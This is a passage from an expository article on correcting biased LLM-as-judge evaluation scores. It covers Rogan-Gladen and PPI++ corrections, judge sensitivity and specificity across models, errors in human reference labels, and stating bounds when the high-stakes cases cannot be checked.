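Here $\theta_A$ is A's true score, and $\Delta_{\text{sens}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{spec}}$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for A minus those for B. $J$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. For Gemma in biology, the predicted bias is −46 points, which accounts for most of the actual −52.

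Qwen's score was wrong even after a correction based on Qwen's own answers. The error rates measured on those answers implied that the judge would accept 88% of Qwen's test answers, but it accepted 82.6%. Dividing this small gap by Qwen's $J$ of 0.38 produced an error of 14 points, so the corrected score was 57.7% instead of 71.8%.

PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it made Gemma's lead three times too large, and both of its intervals missed the true value. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the raw and shared scores again put the wrong model ahead, and PPI++ again overestimated the lead.

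Fiedler proposes checking the value of $J$ for each model, and the difference between those values, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, both checks clearly showed a problem. $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma, with an interval that included zero, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Measuring $J$ in the convoy example would similarly give 0.4 for System A and 0 for System B.

A shared correction can pass these checks and still be wrong. In mathematics, $J$ was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference just included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie, when it was really 0.3 points ahead. The correction can be badly wrong even when $J$ is the same for both models. For example, if $J$ is 0.4 and the judge's sensitivity is 10 points higher and its specificity 10 points lower for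 one model than for the other, the corrected difference between the models is off by 25 points. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well.

Raw scores can also compare two models correctly by accident. In law, they put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, almost exactly the true 2.6. But the judge scored Gemma at 72.3% when Gemma was right only 33.4% of the time. The gap came out right because the judge inflated Qwen's score by about as much.

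The checks require trusted grades for both models, which removes much of the benefit of sharing a correction. Fiedler suggests that once evaluators have shown that a judge treats a set of models alike, they could share a correction among those models in later tests. Fiedler also asks evaluators to report which correction they used, where its error rates came from and what their intervals include, and to make weaker claims when $J$ is low or differs between models.

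### When the trusted answers are wrong

Trusted answers can contain errors too. Choi and colleagues show that if human checkers make independent errors, the evaluator can correct for them with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using the checkers' sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the checkers' answers to the high-stakes questions are wrong 5% of the time. A would then appear to score 86% instead of 90%, and B 68% instead of 70%. The formula restores both figures, but someone has to measure the 5%, for example by having a panel settle a sample of cases. Beyond a certain point, more checks won't make the score more precise, because the remaining uncertainty is in the checkers' error rate.

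The formula fails if the trusted source shares errors with the reference. Suppose 18 of the 50 high-stakes references are wrong, and in three of those cases the burial registers missed the same deaths as the news. The evaluator would find only 15 wrong references and correct B's score to 70%, although its true score is 64%. A is right 90% of the time but would score about 85%, because it would lose marks for correct answers that include deaths neither source recorded. A's lead would appear to be 15 points instead of 26. A larger sample from the same registers would produce the same result.

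Errors in human labels also distort a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity. Correcting this distortion requires the judge's errors to be independent of the human errors. Choi and colleagues say that a single label per answer generally can't determine the true score when the human labelers' reliability is unknown, and they suggest repeated labels or expert review.

### When the error rates are only roughly known

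Evaluators often know only a range for a reference's reliability. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that bounds on sensitivity and specificity directly give bounds on the quantity of interest. If both are between 0.65 and 0.75 for System A, its observed score of 66% means a true score between 78% and 100%, so an uncertainty of just 5 points in either direction makes the score hard to use.

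Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use such ranges to get a more precise single estimate. Their method uses a few human labels and many judge labels to estimate how often a model fails, along with the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate. It searches for the combination that best explains all the labels, but allows only detection and false-alarm rates within plausible ranges. By default, those are the 75% intervals from the human-labelled cases. If people found ten failures and the judge caught eight of them, the method would allow detection rates between about 60% and 88%.

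The restriction keeps a few odd labels from producing absurd error rates, but it adds bias if the true rate is outside the range. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version with separate ranges for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced that error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

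More labels reduce random error but not the bias from a wrong assumption, so the unrestricted method eventually becomes more accurate. Shen and colleagues prove this for judges whose error rates the evaluator fixes at exact values. When failures are rare, the assumed false-alarm rate matters more than the assumed detection rate. If a model fails 5% of the time, 95 of every 100 replies could trigger a false alarm and only five could be missed failures, so a mistake in the false-alarm rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the detection rate.

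### When nobody can check the cases that matter

Sometimes an evaluator can get trusted answers for the routine cases but not for the high-stakes ones, perhaps because the roads are closed. Applying the routine error rate to both would be a mistake. If 2% of the routine references are wrong, using that rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula would raise System A's high-stakes score only from 66% to 67%, while its true score is 90%.

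The evaluator can state bounds instead. If investigators reach 30 of the 50 high-stakes districts and A was right in 27 of them, its score on all 50 must be between 54% and 94%, depending on the other 20. Choi and colleagues give this calculation for any set of strata. The bounds don't depend on why the investigators couldn't reach the other districts, so stating them is safer than treating the 30 as a random sample.

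If the evaluator can't get trusted answers for any of the 50, they have only the worst-case bound from the references' estimated error rate, which put A's weighted score between 61% and 93%. Trusted answers for all 950 routine cases would only raise the lower bound to 62%. The aid agency would therefore learn almost nothing about the score it cares about by paying to check routine cases.

Another option is to wait for the outcome. A shadow on a scan may become an obvious tumour within a year, and burial registers may fill in after a siege. The evaluator can record the systems' answers now and score them once the outcome is known, as long as the systems can't revise them. The wait could be long. The near-complete record of deaths in Kosovo, for example, took more than a decade. Some outcomes may also never become known. If a hospital performs biopsies only on patients whom the system flagged,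 the biopsies will show its false alarms but none of the tumours it missed.

If a decision can't wait, the evaluator can narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, reports its retrieval system's accuracy as a range from 5.2% to 24.4% because the researchers couldn't determine how much contamination remained in their data. The paper states that this range is not a confidence interval. The researchers tested their conclusions across the whole range. A filter for choosing which cases to answer improved accuracy by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3 throughout, so they kept that claim. The improvement was largest in the middle of the range, so testing only the ends would have missed the peak. Their system's lead over a frontier language model would disappear with about 6% residual contamination, and they based no conclusion on that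 lead.
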